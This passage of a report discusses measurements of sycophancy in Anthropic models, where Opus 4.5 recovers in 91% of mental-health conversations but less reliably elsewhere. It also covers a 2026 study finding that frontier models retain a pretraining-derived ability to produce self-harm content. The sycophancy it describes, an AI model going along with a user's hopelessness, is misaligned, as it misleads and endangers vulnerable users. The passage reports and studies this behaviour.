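The low scores overstate the problem, because Anthropic didn't select conversations that had gone wrong, and some may have needed no correction. When another model played the user from the start, all three models showed 70% to 85% less sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Still, Opus 4.5 did much better in conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental-health struggles, where Anthropic had put a lot of effort into training it. It recovered in 91% of them. A model can evidently learn to resist agreeing with users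 on one subject without learning to resist it everywhere. If a user's hopelessness first appears in a conversation about money or a failed relationship, the model may agree with it before there is any sign that the conversation is about suicide.

### The capacity that remains

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that all 23 frontier models it studied could still produce harmful content, including content about self-harm. The paper attributes this ability to knowledge from pretraining, which fits Lee and colleagues' account of toxicity in a much smaller model.

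This doesn't show that the capacity comes from forums, because a model trained without any posts from pro-suicide or pro-self-harm forums might have it too.
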